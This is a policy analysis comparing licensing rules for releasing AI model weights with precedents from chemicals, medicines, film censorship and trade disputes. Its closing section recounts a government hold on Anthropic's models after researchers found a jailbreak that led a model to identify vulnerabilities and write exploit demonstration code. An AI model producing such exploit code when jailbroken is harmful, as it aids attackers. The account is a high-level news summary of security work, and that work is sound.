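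Several member states had separately banned crops that the EU had already approved. The panel was stricter about these bans and found that none was based on a proper risk assessment. The European regulator had assessed the same products and judged them safe enough.

The ruling did little to help the companies that had been waiting. Because the EU had approved a relevant product while the case was running, the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium. The panel had expected to finish by March 2005 but postponed its report repeatedly, in some cases because the parties asked for more time. In February 2008, the EU was still in talks with the three countries, according to the WTO (2008). An AI developer could not have brought such a case, since only governments can complain to the WTO.

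### What an American court can order

American developers could sue the regulator themselves. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, requires them to decide matters within a reasonable time and lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". To judge whether a delay is unreasonable, courts usually apply six factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 case known as *TRAC*:

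- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable set by Congress can help define what is reasonable.
- Delay is harder to excuse when health and welfare are at stake than when the stakes are only economic.
- The court should consider what other work the agency would have to postpone.
- It should also weigh the interests that the delay harms.
- It can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith.

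Under these factors, a court may tolerate a longer delay for an AI developer, because the developer's own losses are economic and the agency can cite health and safety as a reason to take its time. A statutory deadline would help the developer but might not be enough. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had missed a 180-day legal deadline for deciding on Barr's generic drugs. The appeals court agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to order faster decisions, because moving Barr to the front of the line would have pushed other applicants back. An AI developer whose application was delayed by a shortage of reviewers would face the same problem.

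Even a developer that wins a lawsuit over an agency's delay usually gets only a decision, which may be a refusal. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that a court can order an agency to take an action the law requires, but cannot dictate the result if the law leaves that to the agency. An order to decide may therefore achieve little, as it did in a dispute over the pesticide chlorpyrifos. Environmental groups petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency in 2007 to ban its use on food. In 2015, an appeals court ordered the agency to respond, and in 2017 the agency refused the petition. The groups had to challenge the refusal separately, and they won in 2021.

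An AI developer could likewise sue over a refusal. The court would ask whether the decision was "arbitrary or capricious", for instance because the agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem or offered an explanation that contradicted the evidence. If the developer won, the court would normally send the application back to the agency, which could refuse it again with better reasons. This could take years, while open models catch up with closed ones in months.

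A challenge to the agency's authority could achieve more, because a court could lift the hold altogether if the agency had no authority to impose it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has such authorization over the release of AI models, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that the Court's rulings leave little room for federal regulation of open weights. The argument is relevant to the White House review that Conner calls a de facto licensing system, but it would be much weaker once Congress passed a clear licensing law.

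Mark and Scher also consider the constitutional right to due process, which protects an existing entitlement more strongly than the hope of gaining one. A developer that has never had a permit would struggle to show that it was entitled to one. The law could create an entitlement by promising approval to anyone who meets stated criteria, but a demand for evidence that has become a ban is unlikely to have criteria that a developer could meet.

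### Film censorship and the speech question

Developers would have much stronger rights against delay if courts treated weights as speech. In 1962, Ronald Freedman showed a film at a Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved the film but still prosecuted him. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that, within a brief period set in advance, a censor must either license a film or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove that the film can legally be banned, and the court must decide promptly.

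"Brief" can mean only a few days. The Court pointed to a New York procedure as a possible template, which provided a hearing within a day and a ruling within two days after the hearing. In 1971, the Court allowed customs officials 14 days to go to court over seized obscene material and the trial judge 60 days to decide. A regulator that needed months to test a model would have trouble meeting such limits, unless the developer had to finish the tests before applying.

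*Freedman* also conflicts with the burden of proof in an evidence gate. Mark and Scher classify a release permit as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement that officials approve expression before it is published. If the First Amendment covers weights, they argue, such a permit system is lawful only with clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Yet they also want models released only when the government can assure the public that the models are safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, the government cannot give that assurance, but it may also be unable to justify a refusal. Applying the full *Freedman* rule would therefore make an evidence gate close to an objection rule.

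Courts do not apply the full rule to every permit.

| How a court might treat a release permit | What the First Amendment would require |
|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | Nothing |
| Like a permit for an event in a public park (*Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, 2002) | Adequate standards and effective court review |
| Like a license for an adult business (*FW/PBS v. Dallas*, 1990, lead opinion) | A decision within a fixed time and prompt court review |
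| Like film censorship (*Freedman*) | Both of these, with the government going to court and bearing the burden of proof |

Mark and Scher think weights are probably not protected, because nobody uses billions of individual numbers to express ideas to other people. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The training code probably is protected, since people write and discuss it.

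The comparison comes from the case of Daniel Bernstein, which Lawfare recounts. Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program and a paper about it, and the department refused both. A district court held that the source code, which people can read, was speech, and a panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999. The case still settles little about model weights, because the panel did not extend its holding to object code and the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

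Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* supports Mark and Scher's view, arguing that a limit on transmitting weights targets what the weights do rather than what they express. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be treated as "pure speech". If so, the limit would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a narrow rule that serves a compelling interest.

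Mark and Scher believe a safety rule could pass even this test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for a loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too speculative. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the page where Scher's institute published the work, calls the analysis a starting point.

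The disagreement matters less for drafting a law than for predicting the outcome of a lawsuit. Vagle would build in First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are protected, but they also advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. A deadline and quick court review would also guard against a de facto ban, whether or not the Constitution requires them.

### What the EU's AI Office can do

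Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, developers do not need permission to publish a general-purpose model. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the model's weights are open. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

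The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. It can also run its own evaluation of a model if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Under the same article, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

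The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" for measures to reduce risk, but restricting or recalling a model need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect solid evidence before upholding a recall, since EU measures must be proportionate. Developers can offer binding commitments to avoid an order, or challenge a decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can fine developers who disobey an order up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

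A slow or understaffed AI Office therefore cannot block a release by doing nothing. The greater danger is that it acts too late. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk test, which may be before training ends. But the developer can publish without waiting for a reply, so an order could arrive after the weights are public.

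## What happened with chemicals and medicines

In 2016, the United States moved new industrial chemicals from an objection rule to an evidence gate. The agency, the kind of notice it reviewed and the 90-day deadline stayed the same, so the change shows fairly directly what happens when a legislature reverses the default outcome. Medicines offer a second comparison, because American law uses one default for starting human trials and the opposite default for selling the drug.

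### New chemicals before and after 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it started making a new chemical. If EPA raised no objections in that time, the company could go ahead, as *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains. This was an objection rule with D set at 90 days.

EPA often had little evidence for objecting to a new chemical. Companies did not have to run safety tests before filing a notice, and the law made it hard for the agency to demand them. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal finding about risk for only about 20% of submissions. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review, which let those chemicals go to market.

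The 2016 amendments require EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production can begin. EPA can clear a chemical without restrictions if it finds the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. It can also allow the chemical with restrictions, such as protective equipment for workers or limits on use, or block it, for instance until the company supplies test results. The agency still has 90 days and can extend that by up to 90 more. If it misses the deadline, it generally must refund the company's fee, but production still cannot begin.

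By August 1, 2025, EPA had finished with 2,321 notices under the new rule. It had cleared 787 chemicals (34%) without restrictions and 1,036 (45%) with restrictions. Companies had withdrawn 475 notices (20%), and EPA had blocked 23 chemicals (1%). A federal appeals court later threw out nine of the 23 blocking orders. Under the old law, 20% of chemicals received a finding and EPA could have restricted only those, so the share with restrictions has at least doubled.

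Under the new rule, EPA therefore seldom refuses a company outright, but its reviews are very slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) repeats that figure and adds interviews with 19 manufacturers, 16 of which reported delays. An on-time rate for the years before 2016 would not be comparable, because a company could proceed on day 91 whether or not EPA had finished.

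The delays continue. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a tracker run by the industry's main trade group, counted 453 new chemicals under review on May 28, 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) put the wider backlog, including applications for exemptions, at 571 on June 1, down from 584 in January.

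Companies are responsible for some of this waiting. In August 2025, 133 of EPA's 427 pending notices were waiting for companies to send more information or sign an order. EPA cleared more than 1,800 chemicals in about nine years, but for much of that time it received notices faster than it could finish them. No one decided to stop approvals, the way European governments did with genetically modified crops.

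### How much the rule explains

EPA estimated that having to make a finding on every chemical increased its workload about fivefold. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, reports that EPA has blamed the missed deadlines on shortages of staff and money, while GAO blamed the lack of a standard review process. GAO found that the division in charge did not follow most of 13 recommended management practices. For example, the division's draft strategic plan set five goals without identifying the resources each would need.

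Independent sources also support EPA's explanation. The agency's inspector general found that it had too few staff to complete reviews on time, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. The advocacy group PEER, which has accused EPA managers of altering risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market, said that 36 scientists were handling all the requests (Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*).

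EPA's yearly figures help separate these causes because the statute did not change over those years. The rest of the completed reviews were of the few chemicals EPA blocked.

| Fiscal year (ends in September) | Notices received | Reviews completed | Cleared without restrictions | Cleared with restrictions | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 | 271 | 128 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 42 | 151 | 69 |
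| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 | 79 | 54 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 177 | 92 | 49 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 | 53 | 48 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 34 | 83 | 30 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 | 86 | 39 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 | 132 | 34 |
| 2025, to August 1 | 138 | 126 | 25 | 87 | 14 |

In fiscal 2019 and 2020, EPA completed 721 reviews and received 396 notices, so the queue shrank by about 325. Over the next four years it completed 692 and received 858, and the queue grew by about 166. So a rule that requires proof of safety does not necessarily make the queue keep growing, even when the agency has too few reviewers.

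But EPA shortened the queue partly by being less strict. It cleared two-thirds of the chemicals without restrictions in 2019, but only 14% in 2023. Between those years the presidency passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. Environmental groups complained that reviews in Trump's first term amounted to rubber-stamping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. EPA also denied more applications for exemptions, most of which were for chemicals made in small volumes. It denied none of the 309 applications it completed in 2019 and 119 of the 304 it completed in 2022.

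If Congress wrote "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" into a law on releasing model weights, two administrations could likewise interpret the phrase so differently that most models would pass under one and few under the other.

The queue was also easier to reduce in 2019 because the number of notices fell by half that year. The American Chemistry Council attributes the decline since 2016 mainly to the amended law and uncertainty about review times. Both may have contributed, but EPA also raised the standard filing fee from $2,500 to $16,000 at the start of fiscal 2019, and some companies probably filed early to avoid the increase.

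No one can say exactly how much of the delay comes from the rule and how much from staffing, because Congress changed the rule for every new chemical on the same day and left no comparison group. The rule created the extra work, and it also makes chemicals wait when EPA has too few reviewers, whereas before 2016 they went to market without a finding. How long they wait depends on how many reviewers EPA has, how well it manages them and how much proof the reviewers want.

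The program's funding is not secure either. Company fees pay for roughly a quarter of it, and EPA's authority to collect them was due to expire on September 30, 2026 (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act*, 2026). Congress extended that authority in a temporary spending law that Trump signed four weeks before the deadline (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). If the fees had lapsed, EPA would still have had to review every chemical.

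### Whether the new rule made chemicals safer

The benefit of the 2016 change is hard to measure because EPA counts restrictions rather than illnesses prevented. More chemicals now have limits on their use. Some of those limits must prevent harm, unless EPA is wrong about nearly all of them, but others may restrict harmless chemicals. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell calculates that EPA regulated 84% of new chemicals in some way in fiscal 2025. Either most new chemicals need controls or the agency has become very cautious, and it is impossible to tell which from the agency's statistics.

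The withdrawals are also ambiguous. A company may withdraw a notice because its plans have changed, because it is tired of waiting, or because EPA staff have indicated that the agency will refuse. If many of the 475 withdrawals were of the third kind, EPA review effectively stopped far more chemicals than the 23 in the official count.

Delay can also make people less safe. The 1976 law let about 60,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review, and a company that cannot get a new chemical approved may keep using one of them. Six of the 19 manufacturers told GAO that slow reviews gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. Similarly, a hold on a well-tested new AI model could keep people using an older open model with weaker safeguards.

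After ten years of late reviews, Congress has considered changing the rule again. At a Senate hearing on a draft bill in March 2026, Senator Alex Padilla worried that chemicals would be approved because an understaffed EPA had missed a deadline. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under Biden, said this would be like going back to the 1976 law. *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, a lawyers' analysis on JD Supra, mostly disagrees with that reading and finds only one narrow pathway in the draft that would let a company proceed without a completed review.

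### Two defaults for one medicine

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first files an application with the FDA. It may begin the trial 30 days later unless the agency orders a clinical hold.

This resembles an objection rule, except that the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. Within the 30 days, it can order a hold because the trial would expose people to an unreasonable risk or because the application doesn't contain enough information to judge the risk. The default then reverses, and the trial cannot start until the FDA lifts the hold. A legislature could write the same power into an objection rule for weights, so that the regulator would have to act by D but could act on missing evidence as well as on proof of danger.

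The FDA can let a first drug trial start unless it objects, because such a trial usually involves fewer than a hundred people. The participants have consented, an ethics board has approved the plan, doctors monitor them, and the agency can halt the trial at any time. The closest equivalent for an AI model is hosted access for a small group of users. Publishing the weights is more like selling a drug with no way to recall it.

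Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug also took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Thalidomide's American distributor applied in September 1960. The FDA's Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The drug was still off the American market when reports of birth defects arrived from Europe late in 1961. Because there was no limit on these restarts, Kelsey could in effect require evidence of safety before the drug was sold. Congress wrote that requirement into law in 1962, and since then a company has needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, however long that takes.

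The FDA often took a long time to review drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average review time of 33 months in 1991. The next year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees to the FDA and the agency commits to review targets. The target for most drugs was 12 months, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997. The target is six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. The FDA aims to decide 90% of applications on time. By 2001 the average review time had fallen to 19 months.

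If the FDA misses a target, the drug stays off the market, just as a new chemical does when EPA is late. But the FDA has much more to lose than EPA. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) explains that missing the targets could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for staff. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent each year reviewing new drugs. Its drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

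The FDA's record is the best evidence that a rule requiring proof of safety can work at a reasonable speed. The EPA and the FDA both have review deadlines, and both keep a product off the market when they miss one. The FDA had more money, more reviewers and a strong reason to finish on time, and its reviews became faster.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The targets changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they calculated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month target, approval was eight times as likely in month six as in month four. By month eight, after the target, the likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the targets existed, month six had been a slow month for approvals. For standard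 drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when Congress changed the target.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether rushed approvals are less safe. They compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the FDA later added a "black box" warning, its strongest kind, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

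The FDA found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter published revised figures in July. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, the rates were now 15% for the 88 approved near the deadline and 5% for the 226 others. In a 151-page memo, Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" warnings but argued that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. Carpenter also released the raw data and maintained that the conclusion was still right.

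The revised percentages amount to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others. Because these numbers are so small, a few corrections reduced the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold. Most of that change came from the four or five missing warnings, which were roughly enough to raise the second group's rate from 3% to 5%.

In a 2011 paper, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison for drugs approved from 1993 through 2007. They accounted for the disease each drug treated, the year of application, whether the drug had priority, how many drugs already existed for the disease, and the company's experience. The results are odds ratios, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

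| Later event | Odds ratio for approval in the two months before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 |
| New black box warning | 3.27 |
| Company stops selling one or more dosage forms | 1.54, not statistically significant |

Drugs approved near the deadline also had more safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues suggest, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that reviewers short of time may neglect the last stages of a review, such as writing label warnings and planning how to manage known risks.

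Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 figures, also disputed the later paper. *Time Enough for Safety*, his comment with Schick and Lanthier, argues that the paper's analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used a data set with several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding those variables, the three found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

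Difficult drugs take longer to review, so the drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier from the start. This may explain some of the difference Carpenter found. But the comparison group includes drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline, and these were presumably at least as difficult. If difficulty explained the whole difference, those drugs should have raised the comparison group's rate too.

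More evidence comes from deadlines that no law imposes. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. About 15% of American approvals came in December, compared with the 8% or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the week before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or Europe. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including deaths. These drugs did not appear to be newer or more complicated than others, and American companies did not seem to time their applications for a December decision.

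Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they call this a rough calculation. They couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. Reports of side effects are also incomplete and partly reflect how many people take a drug. Still, their study does not depend on the disputed warnings in Carpenter's data, and its results also suggest that rushed approvals are less safe. Deadlines clearly change when regulators decide. It is plausible, but still unsettled, that they also make some approvals less safe.

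### What a deadline does to the person deciding

In the earlier worked example, the regulator's test missed 20% of dangerous models. If rushing triples the rate of mistakes, as the revised 2008 figures would suggest, the test would miss 60%. The evidence gate would then be worth 12 instead of 16 when the regulator wrongly holds 20% of safe models, slightly less than the 12.5 for the one-year fixed delay. The gate would still be the better rule if the regulator wrongly held less than 18% of safe models, but without the time pressure that limit was 36%.

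Deadlines can also encourage refusals. Carpenter and colleagues studied only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, partly because data on the others were incomplete. They note that rejecting a drug before the deadline often just returns the work to the company and poses much less risk to the agency's reputation. A regulator that reached its deadline for deciding on model weights with the tests unfinished might well refuse release. It would then have an excellent record of timely decisions, while safe models had to start the review again.

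Reviewers would face a different pressure under a rule that ends the hold if the regulator is late. An FDA reviewer who needs two more weeks can miss the target date, and the drug stays off the market in the meantime. If a late review released a model's weights, the reviewer would have to object before the deadline or allow the release. That could lead to hasty objections based on whatever evidence was available. A power like the FDA's to object within 30 days because information is missing would at least let reviewers give the real reason for their objection.

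More staff would reduce the need to rush in either case. Cohen and colleagues also suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year and giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before final approval. A second review would suit model weights if it happened before publication. A law could also give the regulator one short extension for questions it must name in writing, which would remove some of the pressure without allowing an unlimited hold again.

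### How far the comparison reaches

Even a demanding review misses some dangers. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, 4.2% of the drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, and an earlier American study found a share of 2.9% (16 of 548 drugs). The share is similar in the worked example, where about 2.7% of the models released by a gate that wrongly held 20% of safe models would be dangerous. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug and pharmacies can send it back, but released weights can't be recalled, so a regulator of weights that did as well as the FDA would still leave a few dangerous models in circulation permanently.

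Some chemicals are also hard to recall. A company can stop making PFAS, a family of very persistent compounds, but those already in rivers and drinking water will remain for a long time. Mistakenly approving such a chemical is much more like mistakenly releasing weights. Stopping production still limits the damage, whereas people can keep copying weights without the developer's help. Courts can also review a chemical's approval later. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two environmental groups asked a federal appeals court to review EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors. A similar lawsuit over published weights could do little to stop their spread.

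A gate for weights would also lack EPA's most common outcome, approval with restrictions, which the agency gave to 45% of chemicals. Those restrictions work because EPA knows who makes the chemical and can inspect the factory. It can also issue a rule requiring other manufacturers to notify it before they use the chemical in a different way. A developer could put conditions in the license for its weights, but a criminal would ignore them. For models that deserve conditional approval, the regulator would have to choose between full release, refusal, and restricted access without publication. If it refused most of them, a gate modeled on TSCA would block a far larger share of models than the 1% of chemicals that EPA has blocked.

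Time also matters more for AI models than for drugs. A drug that would damage the liver today will still do so in three years, even if an identical drug is on sale in another country. A long review therefore delays the drug's benefits but doesn't make the findings out of date. Open AI models, however, have been catching up with their rivals within months. About two-thirds of the chemicals under review at the EPA in May 2026 had been waiting for more than a year. If reviews of model weights took that long, an equally capable open model might well appear before the regulator reached a decision, and the test results comparing the model with its rivals would be obsolete.

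Medicine's main advantage over AI is the quality of its evidence. Human trials typically last five to ten years and involve thousands of patients, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them are never approved. The trials are informative because the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, and the drug those people take is the same one that was tested. An AI model can change after testing, because people who download it can retrain it.

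Chemicals are probably a better guide than medicines to regulating model weights. EPA often has no laboratory studies of a new substance and has to estimate its effects from computer models or similar chemicals. One manufacturer complained to GAO that the agency would not name the chemicals it had used for comparison. A regulator of model weights would likewise have to infer real harm from indirect tests, and might have to keep some of those tests secret. The FDA became faster with more staff and fees at stake, but its reviews also started with the results of human trials. To match the FDA's speed, a new AI regulator would first need to find reviewers, and it would have to work with evidence more like EPA's.

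## Predictability for developers

Developers who ask for predictable rules may want a short wait, a known end date or a known standard. A known date lets them plan a launch, and a known standard lets them judge, before they apply or even before they train a model, whether it is likely to pass. A law can provide one of these without the others. A 12-month fixed delay gives developers a date but a long wait, while a proof-of-safety rule with a published test gives them a standard but no date. In June 2026, the US government held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI for less than three weeks each, without giving either company a date or a published standard.

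### What a wait costs

Suppose a model's commercial value halves every six months as better models come out. A company that gives away the weights can still earn money by hosting the model, adapting it for clients or selling support, but it earns less as the model ages. After t months, a fraction 2^(−t/6) of the original value remains.

| When the developer may publish | Value left |
|---|---|
| After 14 days | 95% |
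| After 30 days | 89% |
| After 3 months | 71% |
| After 6 months | 50% |
| After 12 months | 25% |
| After either 1 or 23 months, with equal chance | 48% on average |

The last row shows an evidence gate with an average wait of 12 months, the same as the fixed delay in the row above, but the gate leaves almost twice as much value on average. Compared with release at month 12, approval at month 1 gains the developer 64 points, while approval at month 23 loses only 18, because little value remains by month 12. A developer who cared only about average value would choose this gate over any fixed delay longer than about six months and ten days.

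This result depends on the value falling fastest at the start. If the model instead kept its full value until a rival published an equal model in month 18 and then lost all of it, the 12-month delay would lose none of the value and the gate would lose half on average. But open models have recently been catching up in well under a year. If the rival published in month 6, the 12-month delay would leave nothing, and the gate would still leave half on average.

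So average value is a poor argument for a known date. A better argument is that without one, developers, investors and customers have to commit money before they know when the wait will end.

### Commitments made before the date is known

Suppose the reserved servers, support staff and marketing for a launch cost 20 points of the model's original value. Under a six-month fixed delay, the developer spends this money just before the release and is left with 50 − 20 = 30 points.

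Under the gate, the developer has to guess when approval will come. If it prepares for month 1 and gets approval then, it is left with 69. If approval comes in month 23, the model is worth only 7, too little to justify paying for a second launch, and the developer loses the 20 it spent on the first. The average is 24.5. The developer could instead wait for approval before preparing, but if preparation takes three months, the average falls to about 21.5. Including launch costs increases the six-month delay's advantage over the gate from 2 points to at least 5.5.

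The gate still does much better than a 12-month delay, which leaves the developer 5 after launch costs. A known date helps this developer, but not enough to make up for another six months of waiting.

Lenders, however, may prefer the fixed delay. Under that rule, a bank that needs 20 points back can lend against a model that is certain to be worth 25 in month 12. Under the gate, half of such loans would be secured by a model worth 7. An investor with shares in many AI companies can accept that gamble because gains from early approvals offset losses from late ones. A startup with one model and enough cash for one year cannot spread the risk.

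Customers also plan around release dates. A hospital that wants to install a new system in January may choose a weaker model that is certain to be available by then. The developer of the stronger model loses that contract even if approval arrives in December, because the hospital had to decide in the summer.

### Medical devices and the cost of going first

Some of the best evidence on the value of a known standard comes from medical devices. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares how long the FDA took to approve the first device of each type with how long it took to approve later ones of the same type. It uses about three decades of FDA records on high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves.

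The first entrants waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than followers, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a typical follower. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for early entrants. Stern estimated that the extra delay cost a pioneer at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technologically novel a device was, but fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines for evaluating that type of device. Much of the pioneers' delay therefore seems to come from the regulator not having settled what evidence it wants, rather than from reviewers needing time to understand new technology. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be first with a new type of device, which fits the idea that they are least able to withstand the delay.

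The guidelines may not fully explain the faster approvals. An agency tends to write them once it has some experience with a type of device, and that experience could speed up reviews by itself. Approval times also exist only for devices that the FDA eventually approved, so the comparison leaves out companies that gave up.

If a gate for model weights worked the same way, the first open model with a new capability would face the longest review. A 7.2-month delay would also hurt its developer far more than it hurt a device maker. In the halving example, the model would lose 56% of its value. Publishing the criteria early could therefore help developers as much as setting a deadline would.

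### What the 30 days in the June 2026 order precede

The US government began to review advanced models more formally in June 2026, and its first dispute with industry was over the length of the wait. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compares two versions of the president's order. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed version allows up to 30. In the halving example, 71% of the value would remain after 90 days, 95% after 14 and 89% after 30. The White House had planned to sign the order on May 21 but postponed the ceremony over fears for American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

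President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are organizations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and the government helps choose them. Many accounts, including the one from Chatham House, instead describe the 30 days as a testing period before general release.

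The order sets no period between release to these partners and release to the public. The 30-day maximum therefore applies only to the first step, and a developer cannot use it to work out a public release date. The order also has no provision for cases where officials are still worried on day 31. The developer could legally go ahead, because participation is voluntary and the order expressly creates no authority for a mandatory license or permit.

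The order does not offer a known standard either. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate".

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, nevertheless advised developers to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules and customers to prepare for later releases. It also warned that a company that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner itself.

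### The hold on Anthropic's models

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later, the government used export controls to stop both.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The statement adds that the directive did not explain the government's security concern in any detail.

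The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and the government would then lift the control "as soon as possible". The fix was a condition for lifting the control, but Sacks gave no date or test for whether a fix was good enough.

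Anthropic considered the standard impossible to meet because it suspected that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all new releases would have to stop. The company had an interest in saying so, but it also tested the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names eight models that could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do.

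Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company also made promises to the government, including earlier access to its most advanced models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

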